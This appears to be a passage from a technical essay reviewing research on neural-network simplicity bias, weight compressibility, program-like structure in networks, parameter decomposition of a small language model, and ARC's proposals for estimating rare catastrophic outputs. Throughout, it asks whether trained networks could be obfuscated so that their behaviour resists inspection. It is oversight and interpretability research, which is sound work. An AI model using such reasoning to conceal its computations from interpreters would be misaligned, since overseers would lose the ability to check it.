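The second step of the argument compares training with Bayesian sampling, which draws weights at random and discards every draw that gets a training example wrong. For a training set S, the probability that a remaining draw computes the function f is $P_B(f \mid S)$. Training many times from different random starts gives another probability for f, $P_{SGD}(f \mid S)$. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which uses a small random batch of examples at each step. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the two probabilities on their seven-input network, using an approximation for $P_B$, and found close agreement with some scatter. They had to use variants of SGD because plain SGD never fitted the training data completely.

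*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), by Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis, extended the comparison to standard architectures and datasets. A tiny fraction of functions had high probability in the lottery of random weights, and training mostly found those same functions. Even within that small group, a function's probability in the lottery correlated well with its probability of being found by training. Mingard et al. conclude that gradient descent is not the main source of the preference for simple functions. A natural explanation for the correlation is that gradient descent is more likely to run into larger regions of weight space.

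Mingard and colleagues claim this only as a first approximation. In the 2025 paper, they add that gradient descent probably enables feature learning, in which a network develops useful internal representations, and that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from preferences that the training method adds. These may be small corrections when explaining why networks generalise at all, but they matter more for obfuscation, because anyone trying to read a network has to work with its internal representations.

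### Where the preference comes from

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) traced the preference to particular components. They gave many architectures random weights, fed each network a two-dimensional grid of input points, and viewed the outputs as a greyscale picture. They measured complexity by the frequencies of the waves that add up to the picture, by the order of the polynomials that add up to it, and by Lempel-Ziv compression.

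Nearly all the ReLU networks gave simple pictures, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose sharply as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, stopped complexity from growing with the weights. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised complexity. Teney and colleagues also built an architecture with no preference for low frequencies. Its pictures look like white noise when its weights are random. Gradient descent can train it, but it is practically useless.

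The simplicity bias therefore belongs to certain designs, which happen to be the popular ones. Transformers with random weights also produced sequences of low complexity, which supports the view, since nearly all language models are transformers. However, Teney and colleagues note that ReLU networks can also represent complex functions. These need precisely adjusted weights, which random draws are unlikely to produce but gradient descent can find. This limits the comparison with a lottery, because training can reach a function that only a minute share of weight settings produce if each step towards it improves the fit to the data.

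In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where the preference for simple functions hurts performance. They represented the activation function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the current activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve performance on held-out data. For image classification, including classification of digits, a search starting from ReLU ended close to GeLU, a smooth relative already in wide use, and accuracy hardly changed. When the network had to output the digit as a quantity instead of choosing among ten categories, the best activation functions were irregular, the trained networks computed more complex functions, and accuracy clearly improved. On 16 real datasets in table form, where ordinary networks often perform worse than decision trees,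 learned activation functions closed the gap. On algorithmic tasks, they could eliminate grokking, the delayed generalisation seen in modular addition.

These findings come from experiments, but Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, derived a similar bias exactly for a simplified system. In Fink's machine, every layer has k nodes, and each node applies a randomly chosen yes/no function to all k outputs of the layer below. In Fink's example, your mood, happy or sad, depends on Alice's and Bob's in one of 16 possible ways, and each of theirs depends on Carol's and Dan's in one of 16 ways. That makes 4,096 combinations. In 680 of them, or 17%, you are happy whatever Carol and Dan feel. In 168, or 4%, your mood matches Carol's. If the 16 possible ways your mood could depend on Carol's and Dan's were equally common, each would account for about 6% of the combinations.

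The bias arises because the bottom layer's random rules give Alice and Bob a random pair of moods for each of Carol and Dan's four combinations of moods. If your rule makes you happy for three of the four pairs, each of Carol and Dan's combinations has a three in four chance of making you happy. Each additional layer repeats this draw, and the fraction of happy outcomes drifts until it reaches zero or one, where it stays. A gene variant in a small population dies out or takes over in the same way.

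Before the two constant functions dominate, there is a stage in which the probability of any other function roughly halves with each extra bit of information it contains. In *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (2026), Fink puts the critical depth, where this bias is strongest, at roughly 2ᵏ layers for k inputs, or about a million layers for 20 inputs. With 20 inputs and 100 layers, Fink's formula implies that a random machine usually outputs yes for 49% to 51% of input combinations, much like a function picked at random from all possible functions. Individual simple functions are already heavily favoured at that depth, but complex ones outnumber them, as with tanh networks at σ = 8.

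A summary of Fink's result for a September 2026 talk at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences said that hierarchical composition alone generates the bias. That is too strong for neural networks, since Teney and colleagues found that extra depth makes tanh networks more complex. The results probably differ because layers in Fink's machine merge inputs. Once two inputs produce the same pattern in some layer, they produce the same pattern in every later layer. A tanh layer with large weights can instead push nearby inputs further apart.

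### Simple functions with tiny shares

The bound on P(f) implies that a function with a large share is simple, but it allows a simple function to have a small share.

The second statement is also true for a general-purpose computer fed random programs. The probability that such a computer prints a given string is the string's algorithmic probability. If a short program prints the string, random bits have a fair chance of spelling out that program. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) notes that the existence of a short program therefore sets a lower bound on the probability. But a network's weights are not programs in a general-purpose language, and the architecture may have no compact way to express what a short program does.

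An extreme example is the function that adds the busy beaver number BB(9) to its input. BB(9) is the largest number of steps that any nine-state Turing machine (a minimal kind of computer) can take on a blank tape before halting. A few lines of code can run the machine that takes this many steps, count them and add the count to the input, although nobody knows which machine it is. The sum has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. A network that outputs it would have to be larger than the universe, so the function's share in any realistic architecture is zero.

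Ordinary tasks also provide examples, which matters because a defender of this view can reasonably object that nobody trains networks to do what is described above. Copying a binary number from input to output takes one line of code. A fully connected network has no compact way to express "output n equals input n" for all n at once, so it has to learn each position separately. If it is trained only on odd numbers, the last digit is always 1, so it will not reliably copy even numbers. Recognising palindromes is hard for a similar reason.

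Valle Pérez and colleagues give a more general answer. The theory also provides statistical lower bounds, which imply that random draws typically produce functions whose probability is close to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale. Share and complexity are therefore linked for most functions that random draws produce. This result doesn't extend to simple functions with tiny shares, because random draws almost never produce them.

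A defender might also say that the argument needs only what the bound does prove, which is that functions with large shares are simple. If training favours those functions, it will find simple ones, and it doesn't matter which other simple functions it misses. This works when some function that fits the data has a large share, but when the rule behind the data has a tiny share, training may settle on another function that fits. For example, the networks of Power and colleagues in effect memorised their examples of x³ + xy² + y.

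For photographs, the share can be very small indeed. Valle Pérez and colleagues use their approach to bound the error ε on new examples:

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1},$$

where m is the number of training examples, P(S) is the total share of all weight settings that fit them, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. They sorted images into two groups and used 10,000 for training. For a convolutional network, the bound was 13.4% on MNIST, where the actual error was 2.3%, and 48.5% on CIFAR10, where it was 32%. Solving for the share gives P(S) of around 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ for MNIST and 2⁻⁹⁵⁰⁰ for CIFAR10. Coin flips would match 10,000 two-way labels with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Given the images, a plain list of the labels takes 10,000 bits, and for CIFAR10 the complexity bound guarantees a description only about 5% shorter than that. The labels could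 still have a much shorter description, and the network did get 68% of new photographs right, so its preferences clearly match the data to some degree. But the guarantee of simplicity, which the argument against obfuscation relies on, is almost empty here.

### Simple by which measure

These experiments all use computable stand-ins for Kolmogorov complexity, which capture some regularities and miss others, such as the rule behind the digits of π. Teney and colleagues give modular arithmetic as an example of a complex function because its outputs change abruptly as the inputs change, although a very short program can compute it.

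Fink's machine has the same problem in an exact form, because a function's probability depends only on how many of its outputs are yes. With seven inputs, "copy the first input", "go with the majority" and "yes if an even number of the inputs are yes" all answer yes on 64 of the 128 combinations. Each therefore has the same probability as any patternless table with 64 yeses, at every depth. Fink's later summary of *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026) describes the machine as approaching algorithmic probability, but real algorithmic probability would make these three functions far more probable than a patternless table. The description is right for nearly all functions, since nearly all the tables with 64 yeses are patternless, but the exceptions include many of the functions that people would want a network to learn.

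*Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes a related criticism of the work by Mingard and colleagues. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, and no computer can carry it out. Any predictor that can run corresponds to some computable way of measuring description length, so it always prefers simplicity in some sense. Finding out which sense applies to neural networks is useful, but it only begins to explain why they succeed.

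The defenders reply that the choice of measure makes little difference. Mingard and colleagues say there is nothing fundamental about Lempel-Ziv, since other measures give similar results, and Teney and colleagues found that their three measures correlate closely. This is good evidence that the bias is real and broad, but it doesn't show that the bias extends to regularities that all the measures miss. Teney and colleagues report that different activation functions produce distinctive patterns that none of their three measures captures.

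Using a computable measure helps the view on the narrower question of obfuscation. If a compressor shortens the table of a network's outputs, then an efficient method has found a short description of the function, so nothing about the outputs remains hidden. But the compressor needs the whole table. For seven binary inputs the table has 128 entries, and for a 28 × 28 image in pure black and white it would have 2⁷⁸⁴, which is too many to write down.

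### What a simple function leaves open

Even if all these objections fail and a trained network's function always has a short program, the network could still be obfuscated. By definition, an obfuscated network has a short account that no efficient method can recover. Apart from what the reader already knows, that account would also be a short description of the network's function, so we would expect the function to be simple. Simplicity therefore supports the claim that a short account exists, but it isn't evidence that any efficient method can recover it.

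The experiments could not have settled the second half, because they treat two runs as the same result if they give the same labels, however much their weights differ. P(f) likewise sums over every weight setting that computes f, readable or not. We can't infer from a high P(f) which of those settings training reaches, a question that a later section covers.

The image experiments also cover only chosen inputs. Mingard and colleagues define a network's function by its labels on the training and test images, so they don't count its behaviour on any other image. Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that special behaviour on rare inputs makes the full function more complex. At the steepness seen at σ = 1, a hundred extra bits would cut the function's share by a factor of about 10³⁰, so training would be very unlikely to add such behaviour by accident. This reply is weaker if something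 in the training data rewards the behaviour, because gradient descent can then find settings that random draws would miss.

The best remaining defence of this view is that training is unlikely to find weights that conceal how they work. Such weights presumably need precise tuning, so they take up very little of the volume of settings that compute the same simple function. If training picks settings roughly in proportion to volume, it will miss them. This is plausible for deliberately built obfuscation, but the comparisons between training and sampling tested functions, so they don't show that training picks weights this way. Even if it does, the typical settings may not be readable. A typical setting could spread a simple function over thousands of neurons, with no part that a reader would recognise, even though nothing in it was designed to conceal.

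Defenders can add that when a function has a large share, many of the weights are free to vary, so only a small part of the network determines what it computes and a reader could concentrate on that part. This claim is about how far the weights compress. The evidence for it comes from the volume around a particular trained network, rather than the function's total share, and the local learning coefficient describes that volume.

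## The view that compressible weights contain a program we can recover

Two networks can give identical outputs even if one looks up its answers in a stored table and the other computes them. Any measure of the function is the same for both. Zach Furman, one of the researchers who introduced the local learning coefficient, argues in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026) that two such networks have learned different programs, and that deep learning works because training is in effect a search for simple programs. This suggests another case against obfuscation, in three steps: a trained network contains a program, its weights compress because the program is much smaller than the network, and a good enough method could read the program out of the weights. Furman argues at length for the first step and sketches the second. On the third, Furman claims only that failing to find a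 program so far doesn't show that there is none.

### Between the weights and the function

In Furman's picture, the weights determine an effective program, and the effective program determines the function. Furman compares a network to an FPGA, a chip with a generic grid of logic components that an engineer can configure into many circuits. Every configuration of a given chip takes the same number of bits, but the circuits range from trivial to complex, because a configuration can leave most of the grid unused. Likewise, every network with a given architecture has the same number of weights, but the effective program can be far smaller than the network, because some neurons may never fire and some connections may duplicate each other.

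Furman uses "program" to mean a computation built from simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. Without that limit, a single piece could take all the inputs and be a lookup table for the whole task.

The middle layer, the weights, also matters for learning. A function is simple if some short program computes it, but gradient descent can't search all possible programs. It can use only the current weights and the effects of small changes to them. Two settings of the weights that compute the same function have the same loss, but a small change can affect them differently, so further training may lead to different results. Furman therefore prefers to say that training finds simple programs, while agreeing that the parameter-function map favours simple functions.

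The best evidence for effective programs comes from networks that people have managed to interpret. Besides the modular-addition transformer, *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes Olah and colleagues' 2020 study of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. One of its neurons responds to dog heads, and its strong incoming connections come from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network uses the same edge detectors to recognise wheels, faces and buildings, much as a program calls one subroutine from many places.

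Results this clean are very rare. Furman explains why with a thought experiment in which neuroscientists study the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that ran Atari games. They can measure the voltage at any transistor, or disable it and see what happens to the game, but they have no source code. The chip runs programs, but they would fail to understand it because subroutines and variables have no simple counterpart among the transistors. One transistor might help to calculate the score, draw a figure and play a sound. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things may look messy for the same reason. Furman considers the clean cases "exceptions in their legibility" and otherwise ordinary. Heavy regularisation and a shallow architecture happened to push the modular-addition program into a form that people can read, and sparse connections did the same for InceptionV1.

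The analogy shows that we can't conclude a network contains no program just because it looks messy. It doesn't give us a reason to think a program is there, since we know that the 6502 runs programs because people designed it to. It also gives no reason to expect that anyone will find the right level of description. An obfuscated network would look just as messy neuron by neuron, and it too would have a short program at some other level. Furman's account of the exceptions does predict that tighter constraints during training should produce more readable networks. Transformers trained with most of their weights held at zero are one way to test this.

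Furman concedes that nobody has yet defined an effective program precisely. If one network has a subroutine that another lacks, we can gradually change the first network's weights into the second's, and the outputs will also change gradually. The subroutine doesn't obviously disappear at any point, so there is no natural boundary between the weights that contain it and the weights that don't. Furman tries to solve this problem by considering weights that have no effect. A network with dead neurons acts like a smaller network, so the size of the effective program can vary across weight space.

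Even an ordinary program can implement more than one algorithm. Seiller compares two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One subtracts repeatedly and the other takes remainders. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but the reverse isn't true, because there are other ways to find a remainder. A network could similarly have several correct programs at different levels of detail. The modular-addition network has two, one that fits on half a page and one that needs many pages.

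### Turning slack into bits

A commenter on *Deep learning as program synthesis* asked whether simplicity in this sense is really robustness, and Furman answered that it basically is. If many nearby settings of the weights carry out the same computation, the solution doesn't depend on setting them precisely, and the local learning coefficient λ measures how robust it is. This robustness links effective programs to weight complexity, and Urdshals and colleagues make the weight-complexity part exact.

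They use a two-part code. Suppose you want to send n data points to somebody who already has the architecture. You first send a setting of the weights, then the data in a code based on that network's predictions, where likely data get short code words. More precise weights make the first part longer and the second part shorter. Urdshals and colleagues prove that some code of this kind exceeds the ideal code, which uses the true probabilities, by only

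$$\lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1),$$

where m is a whole number that also depends on the shape of the loss, and O(1) stands for an amount that stays bounded as n grows. The first term dominates when there is a lot of data, so with logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the data adds about λ bits.

The term comes from the volume formula for code length, with the tolerance ε set to about 1/n. A finer tolerance uses extra bits to specify differences in the weights that n data points can't distinguish, while a coarser one lengthens the code for the data by more than it shortens the code for the weights. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights gives the exact true probabilities and that the data points are independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the second assumption a severe weakness for language, and get around it by treating each long chunk of text as one data point.

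In classical statistics, λ is half the number of weights. The loss grows with the square of a weight's distance from its best value, so halving the allowed increase in loss narrows the weight's acceptable range by a factor of √2, and each weight takes half a bit more to specify. Neural networks have a lower λ because some changes to the weights don't affect the loss, or affect it much less than a square would at first. Urdshals and colleagues illustrate this with three models of two weights each. The formulas below are simple losses with the same three values of λ.

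| Loss near the best weights | Weights with the lowest loss | λ | Extra bits when a small tolerance shrinks 256-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | one point | 1 | 8 |
| w₁² | a line, since w₂ is free | 1/2 | 4 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | two crossing lines | 1/4 | 2 |

To connect this to practical compression, Urdshals and colleagues consider rounding every weight to the same evenly spaced grid. The weights that round to one grid point fill a small cube, and they require the cube's volume to be no larger than the volume of acceptable weights. For d weights, this gives a budget of about

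$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits per weight.

They present this as a less formal argument, and it has an important gap. A cube can have a small enough volume and still stick out of a long, thin valley. For the second loss in the table, with both weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 1/256, the first weight must be within 1/16 of its best value, which takes four bits to specify, and the second needs none. The formula gives each weight two bits. That total is right for a code that can adjust the precision of each weight separately, but rounding to a shared grid gives both weights the same precision, so it needs four bits for each.

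### Tests on language models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. The models they used had between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights. They took copies saved between training steps 2,000 and 90,000, and excluded later ones because training seemed to have become unstable. For each copy, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss rose by 0.5. This is a generous allowance, since it lowers the probability of the correct next token, averaged geometrically, by about 40%.

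Copies with a higher estimated λ needed more levels. Over a large range of training steps, the points for each model lay close to a straight line, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). The fits leave out some of the saved copies, and the rounding method failed at step 90,000 for the 14-million- and 70-million-parameter models. Other forms of compression gave less consistent results. With matrices replaced by products of thinner ones, compressibility mostly fell as λ rose, but it levelled off late in training for the largest model. Removing attention heads at random produced curves too jagged to use.

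The straight lines support the formula less than they seem to. The formula predicts the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the lines plot the number of levels itself. Over a narrow range, the two are hard to tell apart. More seriously, λ and the number of levels both rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues report that plotting the levels against the training step gives similar curves. Any quantity that grew steadily during training might fit about as well. A stricter test would compare networks that have trained equally long and reached the same loss but differ in λ.

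The estimates of λ are also doubtful in absolute terms. Urdshals and colleagues randomly vary the weights near their trained values, with a pull towards those values and towards low loss, and measure the average rise in loss. They then multiply this rise by a constant, 30 in these experiments, to get the estimate. An estimate of 100 therefore means an average rise of 3.3, far more than the 0.5 they allow for compression. They list among the method's serious problems that the estimates came out in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. For the largest model, such an estimate makes the formula's leading term around a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, although even rounding each weight to one of two levels takes a whole bit. The theory describes how code length grows as the tolerance approaches zero, and 0.5 is a long way from zero. Urdshals and colleagues therefore only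 compare estimates for the same model at different stages of training, with all settings held fixed.

Even so, the trend shows that networks don't always become more compressible late in training. The modular-addition networks became more compressible as they generalised, but the Pythia models generally became less compressible the longer they trained, which makes sense if they were still learning facts about their text.

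### Short programs as networks

If a short program can do a task, so can a network with compressible weights, provided the network can be as deep as necessary. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) prove this in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* for a small programming language with whole-number variables, addition, comparisons, if-statements and loops.

Their construction gives each variable its own neuron and turns each simple statement into one or two layers. To test whether a whole number x is zero, for example, the network computes

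$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x),$$

which is 1 when x is 0 and 0 for every other whole number. Loops are harder, because a signal passes through each layer only once. The construction therefore repeats the layers for the loop's contents as many times as the loop could ever run, and adds a switch that cancels the effect of any surplus repetitions. The copies are identical, so a description of the weights can give the block once and say how often to repeat it. For a program with L statements and V variables whose values never exceed B, the description needs at most a constant times $L^3V^2\log_2 B$ symbols.

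One of their example programs tests whether a number is prime by trying every product of two smaller numbers. It has 11 statements, 9 variables and 3 nested loops. For inputs up to 100, values can reach 10,000, and the innermost block appears about a trillion times in the network but only once in the network's description.

Chatterjee and Sudijono also show that, of the networks that fit the data, the one with the shortest description will generalise. If the data are n randomly chosen numbers up to N, correctly labelled as prime or not, this network's chance of error on a new number is at most proportional to (ln N)/n, and no other information about primes is needed. But finding this network means searching through descriptions in order of length, and the theorem doesn't cover networks trained by gradient descent. Furman notes that training will practically never find some functions, such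 as pseudorandom ones, even though a network can store them in its weights.

The theorem shows that a short program can be converted into a network with compressible weights. Recovering a program from the weights requires the converse, which is trivially true, since a compressed file of weights plus the code to run it is a program, but that program need not be readable. Chatterjee and Sudijono's construction works for every program in the language, including one deliberately written to be impossible to follow, and the weights of the resulting network compress just as well.

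The prime-testing network also shows that one code can compress weights that another can't. A code that can describe repetition gives a short description of the network, but rounding would use bits for each of the trillion copies. The volume formula would also count bits for every copy, because the weights in each one have to be about right. A high λ therefore doesn't rule out a short program, and a low λ doesn't guarantee a readable one.

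### Slack without parts

If a network still works after its weights are heavily rounded, the weights carry more precision than it needs. But we can recover a program from them only if the network also divides into parts that do different jobs, so that we can study one part at a time.

Consider two networks with 200 weights each. In the first, the loss grows with the square of the error in 100 of the weights, and the other 100 have no effect. In the second, the loss grows with the fourth power of the error in every weight. Each squared weight adds 1/2 to λ and each fourth-power weight adds 1/4, so λ is 50 for both networks and can't distinguish them. A reader can ignore half the weights in the first network but none in the second, because all of them affect the loss even though each is only loosely constrained.

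The first network may also be hard to read, because the free directions in weight space need not line up with individual weights. If only the sum of two weights affects the outputs, there is one free direction, but changing either weight alone still changes the outputs. With thousands of weights, a free direction could be a mixture of all of them, and working out what remains after removing these mixtures would be a separate research project.

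The best reply is to find the parts in a real network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026), by Bushnaq, Braun, Sharkey and colleagues, tries to do this on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The model is tiny by 2026 standards, but it learned from ordinary text, and nobody knew in advance what programs it contained.

### Taking a language model apart

The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, which the paper calls subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures how strongly one pattern is present in its input and adds one pattern to the output in proportion. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share the same neurons. A correction term makes up any difference between the sum and the original matrix.

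For each position in a text, a second neural network estimates how important each piece is to the output there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the pieces and the estimates together. It favours decompositions that need few pieces at each position, and it penalises changes in the output when supposedly unimportant pieces are removed. Some removals are random, and others are chosen by an adversary, a procedure that searches for the most damaging combination of full and partial removals. The adversary and a penalty on frequently used pieces are the main changes from an earlier version of the method.

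Removing any combination of the unimportant pieces must leave the output intact, because a weaker rule would allow cheating. Someone could invent a separate piece for each text that gives the right output on that text, and call it unimportant on all others. Switching on one piece at a time would then reproduce the model's output perfectly, but the pieces would only form a lookup table, built without examining the model's insides. The stricter rule excludes this because the invented pieces interfere with each other when several are on at once.

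Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the decomposition up to 38,912 pieces for the model's 24 main matrices, and it used about 10,000. On average, 205 mattered at any one position. The number used hardly changed when they allowed between half and four times as many pieces, which is good evidence that it depends more on the model than on the tool. By contrast, transcoders, a rival method that replaces parts of a model with simpler stand-ins, used more pieces when more were available.

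Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. One responds to the word "it", another to forms of "to be", and another to words such as "and" and "or". The pieces also fit Furman's suggestion that people have been studying networks at the wrong level. Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but in this model, a single pair of pieces spread over several heads makes the model attend to the previous few tokens. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced that attention, while removing other pieces of the same kind made little difference.

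As a further test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited by hand a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. They changed its output so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter o, as in a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects elsewhere, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer. They also chose this task because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons. Still, they could tell from the piece what changing it would do, which someone looking at the raw weights could not.

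### Short lists of parts and long computations

These results show that at least one small language model has parts with separate roles, and that an efficient method can find many of them. But the method hasn't yet recovered a program. Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, and their method shortens only the list of weights that matter on a given input. The list doesn't cover what happens when the outputs of many pieces are combined in the same neuron and pass through its activation function, where even a few simple pieces can interact in complicated ways. Early checks suggest that the interactions are simpler than they could be, but Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is, and they call finding one an open problem.

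Even the list of parts is short only for one input at a time. Specifying which 205 of the 10,000 pieces matter at one position takes about 1,400 bits, without describing what any of them does. Writing out all the pieces takes 1,536 numbers for each one in an attention matrix and 3,840 for each one in the other matrices, so between 15 and 38 million in total. The matrices themselves contain about 28 million numbers, so the decomposition organises the weights without clearly compressing them. Weights can therefore be compressible without coming in parts, or the reverse.

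The pieces also leave out some of what the model does. With only the important pieces switched on, the loss rises from 2.71 to about 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. When an adversary searches for a damaging combination of unimportant pieces to remove, 20 steps of search change the model's predictions moderately (a divergence of 0.83 from the original), and 320 steps ruin them (a divergence of 40). Bushnaq and colleagues argue that resistance to every such removal is too much to require, because an adversary can add up tiny effects from thousands of unimportant pieces. They suggest requiring resistance only to removals that people are likely to make. That is sensible for editing a model, but it doesn't show how much of the computation a short list of pieces omits.

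In one of their examples, the model sees an opening angle bracket, the letter u, a comma and the letter v, and predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 55%. A graph of 14 pieces reproduces this prediction when all the other pieces are off, but fails completely if an adversary may switch them partly on. When the model predicts the same bracket right after the u, before it has seen the comma, the graph that withstands the adversary has 162 pieces. A reader who saw only the smaller graph would see the main pathway but misjudge how much else was going on.

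In the earlier example of obfuscation, where the results of two routes cancel, removing only one route spoils the output, so the rule about removals makes the method count every piece of both as important. Bushnaq and colleagues intend this, and it is the right choice for a faithful record of what the network does. But the short account of such a network leaves out both routes, so this method would never produce it.

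Earlier versions of the method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models. The language model's true mechanisms are unknown, so the evidence that the method found the right pieces is that they make sense to people and have the expected effects when removed or edited. The graphs that connect the pieces record how strongly one piece influences another on a given text, but calculating the output still requires the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues traced small parts of these graphs by hand for a few prompts. They plan to automate this work to cover the rest of the model, so other AI systems would do most of the interpretation.

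## The view that an explanation can exist without a person being able to follow it

Bushnaq and colleagues expect other AI systems to do most of the interpreting of neural networks. If that happens, an explanation no longer has to be short enough for a person to understand, and a network could have a complete explanation that nobody can follow.

This view has two versions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, looks for explanations that an algorithm can use, whether or not people can read them. Lillicrap and Kording argue that people can understand the procedure that produces a capable network but may remain unable to understand its learned weights.

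### Explanations for an algorithm

ARC wants to know how often a network would do something catastrophic. Suppose a second program, the catastrophe detector, returns 1 if the network's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector's average over all inputs is the probability of a catastrophe. Running the network on random inputs gives a poor estimate if catastrophes are rare, because the sample will probably contain none.

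ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which knowing a network's structure helps to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the network makes them independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly three million runs, while sampling until a catastrophe occurs would take about 10¹⁸.

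A person can follow that argument, but ARC expects most of the structure in real networks to be far too complex for people. It therefore imagines explanations that are written in a formal language and may be as large and incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm would take the explanation and the weights as input and return the estimate. Explanation length is a measure for explanations that people read, so it doesn't apply here.

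ARC calls its target the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta(x)$ be the output of a network with weights θ on input x. An estimator G receives the weights, an explanation π and a tolerance ε. It may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

$$\big(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)].$$

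The estimator's expected squared error must be no larger than that from averaging 1/ε² random runs, and it must take about the same time as those runs. For ε = 1/100, that means matching 10,000 runs. ARC conjectures that every architecture has such an estimator, and that every setting of its weights has an explanation that works and is at most a constant factor longer than the weights.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning it deduces its answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from samples. ARC has no formal definition of this. In its example, the estimator's explanation suggests only that the average output is 0. The estimator then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but the mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural basis for assuming that the other inputs behave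 the same way. ARC accepts this because it believes that, if the network does output 1 on every input, there is a short explanation of that fact.

To illustrate why deduction should keep up with sampling, ARC considers a circuit with yes/no inputs that outputs yes 49% of the time, although a naive calculation gives 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. One possible cause is that different gates share inputs. In the circuit "(A and B) and (B and C)", treating the two brackets as independent gives a 1/16 probability of yes, but the true figure is 1/8 because B occurs twice. An explanation can point out this repetition. Alternatively, the output might depend on only ten of the inputs and happen to be yes for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then the explanation only has to identify those ten inputs, and the estimator can check the combinations itself.

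This first version of the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, the context, and requiring the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts. There are too many contexts for an explanation to list all the answers.

A useful explanation must also be possible to find. In a second version of ARC's principle, an explaining algorithm follows the whole training run and builds the explanation alongside the network, in about the time that training takes. ARC thinks doubling the cost of training would be well worth it to avoid catastrophe. Obfuscation limits what a reader can recover from the weights, but the explaining algorithm also has access to the rest of the training run. The developer of an obfuscated network might therefore have a usable explanation that nobody could reconstruct from the finished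 weights alone.

The results so far show little about trained networks. In 2025, ARC had an algorithm that matches sampling when estimating what share of directions in space satisfy a list of random linear conditions. For wide networks with random weights, it had an algorithm that matched sampling in experiments, and a sketch of a proof. The second algorithm tracks averages, variances and correlations among neurons from layer to layer. Neither problem needs an explanation, since nothing in them has been trained. ARC had only partial results for two-layer networks with a trained second layer, where the correlations this algorithm ignores can be the largest.

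One of ARC's ideas for a general solution ties these explanations to compression. A program is compressible in this sense if it can be quickly rebuilt from a shorter version. If an estimator works without help on every incompressible program, the explanation for a compressible one could be its compressed version. ARC reasons that any structure able to mislead an estimator would also allow a shorter description. It doesn't know whether an explaining algorithm could find the compressed version during training.

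### Coincidences in reversible circuits

ARC's confidence that such explanations exist comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which holds that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect there to be a reason, even if nobody could prove the fact. A trained network's low loss would be an outrageous coincidence for random weights, so it should have a reason too.

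ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. In a reversible circuit, every gate can run backwards, so two different inputs never give the same output. The circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit scrambles them like a random shuffle, each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

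$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

With n = 10, there are about a million such inputs. We would expect 1,024 of them to give outputs ending in ten zeros, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Still, some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

ARC conjectures that there is an efficient verifier, a program that reads a circuit and an advice string, which serves as the explanation, and accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short string (polynomial in the size of the circuit) must make the verifier accept. For 99% of random circuits, there must be no string that makes it accept.

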